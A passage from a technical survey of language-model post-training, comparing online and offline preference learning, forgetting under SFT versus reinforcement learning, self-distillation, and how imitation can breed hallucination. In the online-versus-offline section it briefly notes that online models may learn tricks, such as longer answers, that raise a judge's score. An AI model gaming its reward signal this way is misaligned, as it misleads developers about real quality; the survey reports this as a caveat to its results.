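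| One possible result | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Another possible result | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

In both results A has become three times as likely as B, so the loss is the same. But in the first result A is less likely than before, and the model now gives answer C most of the time. The loss has no term for C, so further passes over the same pair won't reveal whether C is excellent or nonsense.

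Fresh samples would show where the model's probability has gone. If the first of the two trained models writes two answers, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one is C and a 48 percent chance that the pair sets C against A or B. In the second case, the judge ranks C against the other answer, and training can make C less likely if it ranks lower. However, the judge was trained only on comparisons of A with B, so its ranking of C is an extrapolation. Fresh samples are therefore only as useful as the judge is accurate on answers that no person rated.

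Like all on-policy data, they are also limited to what the model itself writes, as the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes.

### Coverage

Theorists discuss this problem in terms of coverage, meaning how well the training data include the answers that a trained model might give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, assume that the pairs come from the reference model π_ref and define coverage by the smallest number C for which

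$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \le C$$

holds for every question x and answer y. Global coverage requires this for every possible policy π, including one that always gives the reference model's rarest answer. If the reference gives that answer once in a million tries, C is a million. Local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, so its C can be far smaller.

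Let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers. Song and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best policy is at most of order C√ε, using the global C for DPO and the local C for reinforcement learning with a judge whose scores are bounded. The bounds differ because of how each method applies the KL penalty. Online training measures the penalty on answers the model writes now, which keeps the model near the reference. DPO is derived from an objective with the same penalty but enforces it only on the answers in the dataset.

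Their counterexample resembles the table above, except that the reference model never gives the third answer. Suppose that DPO learns the rewards of the first two answers almost perfectly, underestimating each by 0.01, and that β is 0.1. The probability of each answer is then multiplied by e^−0.1, or about 0.905. The remaining 9.5 percent must go to the third answer, which makes the reverse KL divergence from the reference infinite. Real language models give every answer some tiny probability, so their divergence would be large rather than infinite.

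If this is the main problem, a model could benefit from its own samples even when nobody ranks them. Song and colleagues tested this with HyPO, which runs ordinary DPO on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unranked samples from the current model. In the table, this penalty would favor the second result over the first without anyone judging C.

HyPO was tested on two Pythia models trained to summarize Reddit posts. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 46.4 percent, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 42.2 percent for DPO, and its KL divergence from the reference model was 27.1 compared with 44.9. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 50.5 percent for HyPO and 44.4 percent for DPO. HyPO adds a restraint to the one DPO already has, so some of the gain may come from the stronger total restraint rather than from whose samples are used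 to measure the KL divergence. Published results for full reinforcement learning on the same task were still better.

A shift toward an unlisted answer can improve the model. Song and colleagues give an example with three equally likely answers, where the model represents the second as halfway between the first and the third. If people prefer the second to the first, DPO moves the model in the direction from the first answer toward the third, and the third gains the most probability. One such move changes the probabilities from 1/3 each to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The preferred second answer becomes less likely, but the model still improves if the third answer is the best.

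### Five explanations for the gap

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough early test. Its models were small even for 2024, so it is now mostly of historical interest, but few later experiments separate the possible causes so well.

They used four public sets of comparisons, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat from the website Chatbot Arena. Because human raters would have been too expensive, they used a preference model with 11 billion parameters to relabel every pair and later to evaluate the finished models. The models in training had 770 million parameters. In online training, a second preference model of that size ranked the answers. It was trained only on the relabeled pairs, so online training had no more access to the larger preference model's labels than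 offline training did.

Both kinds of training used the same loss, IPO. Whereas DPO always gains something by moving two answers further apart, IPO aims for a fixed gap:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} - \frac{\beta}{2}\right)^2$$

The only difference was where the pairs came from. On 2,048 prompts, Tang and colleagues measured how often the large judge preferred a model's answers to those of a fixed, strong baseline. They plotted this win rate against the model's KL divergence from its starting point.

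With both methods, the win rate rose at first as training moved the models further from their starting point, then fell because they began to fit the flaws in their training signal. At the same distance, online training generally gave the higher win rate, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest in summarization and helpfulness. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues tried several settings for offline training and counted the best results, while the online runs used one fixed setting.

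They then tested five others.

**Online training uses more varied answers.** Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model offline on them. In the original order, this reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected. When they shuffled the pairs, the new model trained on the same answers with the same rankings, but most of the answers no longer matched what it would have written at that point in training. On three of the four datasets, most of the online advantage disappeared, and performance was close to that of ordinary offline training. On the Chatbot Arena data, training on the shuffled pairs came much closer to matching the online run.

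One experiment tested whether offline training does worse because the answers in the fixed pairs are too poor. A finished online model with a very high win rate generated both answers in each pair, and the large judge model ranked them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting model, which ended up far worse than the answers it had trained on. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the starting model, which made the data roughly on-policy at the beginning of training.

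**Offline models are worse judges.** A model trained on pairs can also judge answers, by comparing how much training changed the probability of each. The separate preference models were more accurate at this than the offline models. But among the offline models, accuracy had little to do with how well they wrote. Offline models ranked 60 to 70 percent of the fixed pairs correctly, while online models stayed near or below 50 percent, no better than guessing, and wrote better answers. In every run, the preferred answers in the fixed pairs became less likely, most of all in offline training. As in the example with A, B and C, an offline model can rank pairs correctly by lowering the probability of the rejected answers even more.

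**The shuffled online data did worse under IPO because of the loss.** Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better answer in each pair. Online training still did better than training on the fixed dataset in most tasks, though not on the Chatbot Arena data. But unlike with IPO, the shuffled copy of the online data worked about as well as the online run.

The gap narrowed slowly in larger models, with 3 and 11 billion parameters. It closed faster for the shuffled online data in two of the three tasks tested.

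The results for the two losses suggest that fresh samples matter more for pushing down bad answers than for imitating good ones. A good answer is worth imitating whenever the model sees it, but pushing down a bad answer only helps while the model is still likely to write it. After that, pushing it down further can shift probability to answers that nobody has checked. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it also fits the failure of training on pairs from the finished model, since the starting model was unlikely to write either answer.

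### How fresh the samples must be

Tang and colleagues also tried milder shuffling. Performance held up when pairs stayed fairly close to their original position and dropped only with more mixing. This matters for setups like OLMo 3's, which saves time by allowing rollouts from slightly older versions of the model.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much delay is acceptable with a more capable model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran DPO on pairs of the model's own answers and varied how many updates passed before the newest version began generating the answers. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer. For chat, an existing reward model chose the best and worst of several answers. They also ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that weights each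 answer by how its reward compares with its group's average, as OLMo 3's RLVR does. The chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, used GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training | MATH-500, % correct | AlpacaEval, % wins | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| DPO, all pairs written before training | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, new writer every 100 updates | 58.9 | unstable | unstable |
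| DPO, new writer every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, new writer every 5 updates | not tested | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| DPO, new writer every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Offline training achieved a little over half of the online gain in mathematics and a little under half on AlpacaEval. But the answers did not have to come from the latest version of the model. In mathematics, a delay of 100 updates caused no measurable loss, given standard errors of between one and two points. This supports the OLMo 3 developers' choice.

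The offline pairs in this experiment were also the model's own text, generated before training began, so the comparison isolates freshness better than one between a model's answers and other people's. But the chat task had only 1,000 prompts. A full pass took 32 updates and training lasted up to 1,500, so an offline model could train on the same pairs dozens of times while an online model kept getting new ones. Overfitting may therefore explain part of the gap. The reward model also favored long answers, and the online models' answers grew longer. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when they chose which version of each model to keep, and AlpacaEval's score also corrects for it, but the online models may still have learned other tricks that raise a judge's score.

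The results do not bear on the puzzle about information, either. In mathematics, a program checks every new answer against the correct result, so each check gives online training new information. The chat task used an external reward model, which may also have been trained on comparisons that the fixed pairs didn't contain.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain mathematically why refreshing the data helps when new labels are available. At first the model rarely writes good answers, so most comparisons carry little information about which good answer is best. After each round of training, it writes good answers more often, so the next batch covers them better.

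They prove this for a simple class of models in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Let C be the coverage number at the start, R the largest possible distance between the starting weights and the best ones, and ε the final error. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, offline training needs C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, while online DPO needs only the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε). In their worst case C grows roughly as e^R, so with R = 7 it is about 1,100. To reach an error of 0.1, offline training then needs about 110,000 comparisons and online training about 4,900. Both need at least roughly C comparisons, because until then the model has hardly seen a good answer.

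Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of fresh samples on its own. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote pairs of summaries, and a reward model ranked them. One copy of the Pythia model trained for five rounds with new pairs in each, and another made five passes over the first round's pairs. The first copy kept improving, while the second stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass.

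Using fresh samples does not mean the reference model should be refreshed too. Kim and colleagues show that if each round measures the KL penalty from the previous round's model, the effect of the reward accumulates over rounds, and the model eventually gives only the highest-scoring answer. In their chat experiment, a method of this kind peaked at 43.8 percent on AlpacaEval after three rounds and fell to 42.9 after five. In mathematics, however, Lanchantin and colleagues found that never updating the reference made the model's answers more likely to collapse to a very short length.

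### Why judging may be easier than writing

None of this explains how online training can outperform offline training when the judge was trained on the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues looked for an explanation in the difference between the judge's task and the model's.

They first tested whether online training outperforms offline training when both use the same human data. Using Pythia models and the Reddit summarization task, they trained the judge and the model on the same human comparisons from the same starting checkpoint, and used DPO with the same settings for online and offline training. In online training, the model wrote 25 summaries for each post, and the ones the judge rated best and worst formed a new pair. Online training still did better. A round of online training also further improved a model that had already gone through offline DPO, without any more human data.

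"Online" here means that in each round, the model writes one batch of answers and trains on it. Lanchantin and colleagues would call a single round of this offline training. The gain in the first round comes from replacing other writers' summaries, ranked by people, with the model's own summaries, ranked by a judge.

Swamy and colleagues also tested other explanations. Drifting from the reference model cannot be the full explanation, because both methods used the same form of KL regularization. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, although more samples should have helped further if they simply made the best solution easier to find. To test whether judges benefit more than models from the wide variety of writers in the human data, they built a new dataset in which the starting model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners.

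In that last test, online training from the starting model now did about as well as offline DPO, presumably because the two used much the same text. Training on a second batch, which the model wrote after offline DPO, still improved results. Fixed pairs therefore lost their disadvantage when they came from the model being trained, but only until training had changed that model.

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. In their maze example, judging a path only requires checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A limited number of comparisons may be enough to learn how to judge paths but not how to produce them. Online training learns the simple judge from the comparisons, then uses computation to find a model that scores well under it.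 It therefore searches only among models that are optimal for some simple judge, whereas offline training has to search among all models.

DPO treats the model itself as a judge, using its next-token probabilities to score answers. This leaves most of the harder problem of learning to write, because setting a token's probability correctly requires the model to account for how good the rest of the answer can be from there. Judges and models are mathematically equivalent in both directions, but getting from a judge to a model takes a full run of reinforcement learning.

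Two observations support this account. Separate judges ranked unseen pairs more accurately than writing models trained as judges with the same data and architecture, and adding DPO's reference model lowered accuracy further. A judge much smaller than the writing model also picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of the same size, as expected if judging summaries is the simpler task.

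If this account is right, the gap should also vanish when writing a summary is about as easy as judging one. In one test, the summaries were only two words long, so writing them was hardly more complicated than judging them. An online round after offline DPO then raised the win rate by only about one percentage point. In the other test, ROUGE-L, a count of words shared in order with a human summary, replaced the preference labels. A judge needs to know the human summary to compute this score, and anyone who knows that summary can write it down. The online round brought no improvement in this test, although another pass of offline DPO did slightly better, so there was still room to improve.

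Both results fit other explanations too. With two-word summaries, a modest number of samples covers most possible outputs, so coverage theory also predicts a small gap. ROUGE-L depends on reference summaries that a judge cannot infer for new posts, and a judge that learned the score badly would make online training useless however easy or hard the summaries were to write. Another prediction, that offline training should catch up given enough comparisons, remains untested. In the amounts of data Swamy and colleagues tried, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points.

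Tang and colleagues' result with shuffled data is harder to reconcile with this account. The shuffled pairs included every ranking the separate judge gave during the online run, so they already contained any advantage from an easily learned judge. Training on them in random order still did worse than the online run. A good judge and up-to-date samples therefore seem to contribute separately, at least with a loss that lowers the probability of some answers.

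### When fixed pairs keep up

Fresh samples help more when the model changes more during training. If only a few samples can be scored, the model has little time to change, so its first samples remain close to what it currently produces. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applies DPO to a model that predicts protein structures and varies the number of predictions that can be scored. On one protein, online and offline DPO performed about equally with 100 scores. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average of 0.71 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget.

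In Kim and colleagues' chat experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the gap between online and offline training was modest. Three rounds of online DPO scored 45.4 percent on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.3 percent for three passes over fixed pairs. After its first round, the online version was still behind at 39.8 percent. Offline training did just as well on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, a test for common misconceptions, at 57.2 to online training's 55.5.

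*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that pairs from other sources sometimes train a model better than its own pairs, depending on how far its preference training has progressed. This is plausible for a model that rarely writes a good answer, since most of its own pairs then compare two bad answers. The OLMo 3 developers had success with pairs that came entirely from two other models, one strong and one weak. Kim and colleagues also found that, in theory, two rounds are enough even with poor coverage at the start, if half of each batch comes from a fixed set of answers chosen in advance to be as informative as possible. Computing that set for a real language model would be difficult.

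Many developers settle for one batch of the model's own answers, generated before preference training starts. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that this takes fewer resources than continuous sampling and that developers can mix the batch with existing pairs. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses this method for research agents, where a single attempt at a task is slow and expensive. After SFT, the model attempts each task several times, and pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gives about 21,000 pairs in all.

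Continuous sampling can also make the judge less reliable. In Tang and colleagues' online runs, the small preference model became less accurate as the answers drifted away from the pairs it had learned from. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a weak model's rankings to train a stronger one. The method works well on fixed pairs, but the paper warns that, for the same reason, it may do worse online unless the trainer keeps updating the judge as the model changes.

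## Forgetting: what each kind of training does to older abilities

Training a model for a new task can make it worse at things it could already do, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In 2025 several groups reported that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs causes far less forgetting than SFT, even when both improve the new skill equally. In papers from late 2026, researchers dispute how much of that difference comes from the model's own samples.

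### Equal gains, unequal losses

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. Stronger models wrote the SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks for the language models, and on opening and closing drawers for the robot.

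A developer can always reduce forgetting by training less, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As models improved at the new skill, their scores on older tasks stayed almost flat with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains in the new skill came with large losses on older tasks. Using Qwen models with 7 or 14 billion parameters did not improve SFT's trade-off in chemistry.

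The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, D(π₀‖π). It is measured on prompts from the new task, so developers can calculate it without data on old tasks. A quadratic function of this KL explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 percent in a small image experiment, where measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58 percent.

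### Two correct solutions, one nearby

Suppose a model gets half of its answers right, using method A in 40 percent of all answers and method B in 10 percent. Training can cut its error rate to 2 percent in many ways. Here are two, with invented numbers:

| | Method A | Method B | Wrong | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Trained on its own correct answers | 0.784 | 0.196 | 0.02 | 1.27 |
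| Trained on answers from a teacher that prefers B | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 2.86 |

Suppose one model trains on its own rewarded answers, another imitates a teacher that uses method B, and both end up equally accurate. Out of 100 answers, the starting model writes about 40 correct ones with method A and 10 with method B. If training rewards both methods equally and the first model fits the rewarded answers exactly, the wrong answers disappear and A stays four times as common as B. The teacher's answers don't depend on the starting model's habits, so imitating them pulls the second model toward B.

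Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding a model's wrong samples leaves the distribution closest to the model among all those that are always correct. Repeating this step leads to the nearest perfect policy the model can represent. However, the proof assumes a simpler class of policies than neural networks, and it uses the KL in the other direction, D(π‖π₀), which predicted forgetting slightly less well. In the example, the model's own answers also give the lower KL in that direction, at 0.60 against 2.10.

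The image experiment tested this explanation. A small network learned to recognize clothing and to label handwritten digits, where any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. It then trained further on the digits alone. SFT on arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, damaged clothing recognition more than reinforcement learning did. But the task was simple enough to calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's original behavior, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In this experiment, the network could keep its old abilities without training on fresh samples, as long as its targets were close to what it already did.

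### Which part of reinforcement learning helps

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the penalty on wrong answers matters by using a version of reinforcement learning in the chemistry task that rewarded correct answers and ignored wrong ones. Its trade-off resembled GRPO's. SimPO, a relative of DPO, used fixed correct and incorrect answers from other models, and its trade-off resembled SFT's. The penalty therefore made little difference, at least in this task.

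Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested other possible causes on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on general knowledge, SFT on a 70-billion-parameter model's answers raised its score by 11.1 points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the general-knowledge score by 14.6 points with no average drop on other tasks. Removing GRPO's KL penalty changed this trade-off little, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. Using the raw reward instead of its difference from the group average slowed learning but usually kept forgetting low.

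SFT can cause severe forgetting even when the model trains on its own answers. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per question from the starting model and trained it on the correct ones. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama learned general knowledge this way, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 points it lost with the larger model's answers. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the questions, most of the forgetting disappeared, and it learned the new task at least about as well as with ordinary SFT. SFT on filtered answers can therefore nearly close the gap without penalizing wrong answers, provided the answers come from a recent enough version of the model.

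It is hard to explain why training on the starting model's answers failed by saying the target was too far away. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that correct answers sampled from the starting model come from the closest distribution to it that gives only correct answers. Yet the 1-billion-parameter model ended at a KL of 39 from its starting point, compared with 4 under GRPO. It must have gone past the target, perhaps because it memorized a handful of answers per question or because its updates were too large.

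KL also predicted forgetting less well in these experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. When a small Qwen model was learning general knowledge, training on its own old answers led to a smaller KL than training on the larger model's answers (3.0 versus 9.2), but slightly more forgetting.

Reinforcement learning can preserve old abilities even though reverse KL tends to concentrate a model on a few kinds of answer. Chen and colleagues studied this using bell curves to represent old and new abilities. When the model was a single curve that had to move toward the new task, reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL. When the model had a separate curve for each ability, reverse KL moved the new curve and left the old one mostly unchanged, while forward KL took probability from the old one. Even with two curves, reverse KL caused forgetting when the new target was far enough away.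 A language model probably resembles the two-curve case more.

### Does SFT only memorize?

A related dispute concerns tasks whose rules change after training. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used a game in which a model combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. In a navigation task, the model was trained with compass directions and tested with "left" and "right". They started from an SFT checkpoint of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and continued training with either SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation.

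| Task with changed rules | Before, % | After more SFT, % | After reinforcement learning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The card scores are shares of games won, and the navigation scores are shares of correct steps. In text navigation, the model could already use the new directions, so the drop in its score from 80.8 to 1.3 percent is forgetting as much as a failure to generalize. Reinforcement learning had another advantage, because a checker commented on each attempt and the model could try again. The gain on the changed card rule was 0.5 points with one round of checking and 6.0 points with ten. Reinforcement learning failed without SFT beforehand, and it could not restore the performance of a model that had already had too much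 SFT.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found a simpler reason for SFT's failure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with the moves always named "up", "down", "left" and "right". When prompted to use numbers instead, the model never succeeded. But when a program still accepted the old names, the model succeeded 93 percent of the time. It could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore an instruction that never varied in training.

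Giving the moves random names in each training example raised success with numbers from 0 to 89 percent. Adding written reasoning raised it to 98 percent, compared with 69 percent for reinforcement learning. On larger puzzles with two boxes, SFT with both changes solved 40 percent and reinforcement learning solved 10 percent. However, the reasoning examples came from another model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same task. The reinforcement learning run used for comparison was also weak, and with Llama it solved only 43 percent of puzzles of the kind it had trained on.

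The amount of data also matters. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning usually trains on several answers per question, while SFT trains on one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. With one correct answer per question, SFT did worse than reinforcement learning, but it did better with answers from a copy of the same model trained by reinforcement learning than with answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B. Giving SFT as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had, about 39,000, closed most of the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, which SFT imitated in the same way, closed the rest. SFT on a mixture of 90 percent answers from the reinforcement-learned copy and 10 percent from Qwen3-14B beat reinforcement learning.

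Some of these scores may reflect the form of the model's answers more than its reasoning. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per question, the model scored 1.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, far below the score expected from random guessing on a multiple-choice test with up to ten options.

### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but developers often have only example answers. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used such examples in on-policy self-distillation. Their method, SDFT, puts an example answer in the teacher's prompt, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

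On the tool-use data, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42 percent of the problems alone and all of them when it acted as the teacher and could see an example. The teacher's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT on the examples. Giving the model an example therefore changed its behavior less than training it to copy the examples.

Shenfeld and colleagues then taught one model chemistry, tool use and medical questions in sequence. Under SFT, each skill declined once training on the next began, but under SDFT the model kept all three. SDFT also did better than training on fixed text written by the same teacher, in a comparison that covered only tool use, so some of its advantage there came from training on the student's own text and not just from the teacher's quality.

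The method also helped when the examples lacked reasoning. OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 31.2 percent on the medical questions before training. SFT on short answers lowered this to 23.5 percent and shortened the model's reasoning, while SDFT raised it to 43.7 percent. But SDFT took about four times as long as SFT. It also did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to learn much from an example in its prompt. Student models also learned to use phrases such as "Based on the text" when they had been given no text.

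Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, offer a theoretical explanation that models reasoning as a path through a network of steps. Their teacher gets a hint that names only the difficult steps, so self-distillation changes the model's behavior only at those steps. SFT changes it at every step of the example, including steps that older tasks also use. In this theory, much of the benefit therefore comes from leaving the easy steps out of the hint. The teacher in SDFT sees the full example, so the theory may not explain SDFT's results.

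### A lower learning rate

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran several of these comparisons with different SFT settings. They lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and used smaller batches, so the model made more updates. The table gives the change in points on the new task, then the average change on other tasks, for Llama models in Chen and colleagues' setup.

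| New task and model size | SFT, earlier settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, 8B | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Instruction-following, 8B | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| General knowledge, 1B | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Instruction-following, 1B | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Most of the forgetting in these four cases came from the training settings, since the gentler SFT runs forgot less while still using another model's answers. GRPO kept a small advantage in the 1-billion-parameter models. Models trained with gentler SFT also learned chemistry and then tool use about as well as those trained with SDFT, without losing the chemistry.

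Developers who choose settings only by performance on the new task can easily miss better ones. In chemistry, choosing this way raised SFT's performance on the new task by 2.2 points but lowered it on old tasks by a further 7.1. Forgetting after SFT is still common. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that general abilities drop by an average of 33.2 points.

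Lowering the learning rate does not fully solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on its own old answers at a lower rate, it learned the new task less well, even after ten passes. *RL's Razor* tested SFT across a range of learning rates and batch sizes, including some of the gentler settings, and still found a gap, though with a smaller Qwen model.

Training on a model's own samples also seems to make the choice of learning rate less critical. SDFT preserved old abilities over a wider range of learning rates than SFT, and it had a clear advantage when the new task was hard to learn with small updates. With the average drop on old tasks limited to 3 points, SFT gained only 7.3 points on questions from the American bar exam, while SDFT gained 18.5. At high learning rates, SDFT caused serious forgetting too.

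Together with the image experiment, these results suggest that staying close to the starting model's behavior explains the preservation of old abilities better than whose text the model trains on. Training on fresh samples is a fairly reliable way to stay close, but careful SFT often can too. How to measure closeness is less certain. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) argues that SFT's larger weight changes overwrite what reinforcement learning taught. But Joshi and colleagues saw no clear difference in weight changes between runs with and without severe forgetting, which fits the weak link between weight changes and forgetting in *RL's Razor*. KL on the new task is a better candidate, although it correlated only moderately with forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

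## Knowing what one knows: imitation, guessing and hallucination

Fine-tuning can damage what a model already knows, and it may also train the model to claim knowledge it never had. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued this in a lecture on April 19, 2023, available from Berkeley News as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. That same month, Goldberg (2023) set out the argument at length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and concluded that developers must use reinforcement learning if they want truthful answers.

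### The knowledge mismatch

The news site The Decoder reports Schulman's example of a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, *Solo*. If the model learned that fact in its initial training, imitating the correct answer teaches it to report what it knows. If it did not, imitating the same answer teaches it to produce a film title without any basis. Conversely, a writer who doesn't know the answer and writes "I don't know" trains a model that does know to withhold it.

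The right target therefore depends on the model, and a dataset written without reference to the model can't account for that. Goldberg applied this point to training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, a popular practice in 2023. The small model learns to answer confidently when it lacks facts that ChatGPT had, and to decline some questions that it could have answered but ChatGPT couldn't.

On-policy distillation has the same weakness, because a teacher that has learned the film's title will favor it even when the student has no basis for it. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, made-up answers usually score low, so Goldberg expected training to make them rarer.

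The argument holds only if training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it a general habit of guessing, developers have no practical way to find out what it knows, and reinforcement learning favors admitting ignorance over guessing.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) had already described a related problem. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

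Each box appears in half of the recordings, so the imitator opens one at random. But in the recordings, the opened box always contained the prize. The imitator therefore predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it has just picked. Let θ be the location of the prize and a the opened box. The imitator's mistake is to condition on a as if the expert had chosen it:

$$P(\text{prize}|a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize}|\theta,a)\,P(\theta|a) = 1$$

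The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(a), which means that whoever chose the box did so without knowing θ. The choice then provides no evidence about θ:

$$P(\text{prize}|\mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize}|\theta,a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Ortega and colleagues call the first result a self-delusion. It gets worse when the imitator chooses repeatedly. In another of their examples, the best of a slot machine's five arms pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. If the imitator pulls an arm and treats the pull as the expert's, the odds of that arm being best, relative to any other arm, rise sixfold. If the arm then fails to pay out, the odds should fall to a third of that, which is still double what they were before the pull. In one run,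 the imitator pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although it paid out only five times in the whole run. An imitator that treated its pulls as interventions tried more arms and tended to settle on the best one.

Something similar can happen in text. People who write an exact birth date usually know it. If a model guesses a date and then processes it like any other text, the date looks like evidence that the writer knew it, and the model may base what it writes next on the guess.

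More recordings don't solve this. If the imitator opens a different box from the expert, the recording of that game doesn't include what would have happened next, and any recording that starts with the other box comes from a game where the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the imitator act while the expert names the action it would have taken, as in DAgger. The imitator's choices then carry no information about where the prize is, so it learns not to treat them as evidence. Without such training, developers would have to build in assumptions about what the expert could see. This argument for training on the model's own actions is stronger than the one based on experts that the learner can't represent, because it applies even to a perfectly flexible learner with unlimited data.

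However, the expert in this game always opens a box, so even an imitator without delusions would learn to guess and never learn to decline.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

The first careful tests of Schulman's argument date from 2024 and used models that are now old, so they are mainly of historical interest. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) had Google's PaLM 2-S answer each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and counted a fact as unknown if no answer was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size and tested it on other questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best point in training and after 50 passes through the data.

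| Facts in the training data | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right before training | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes right before training | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

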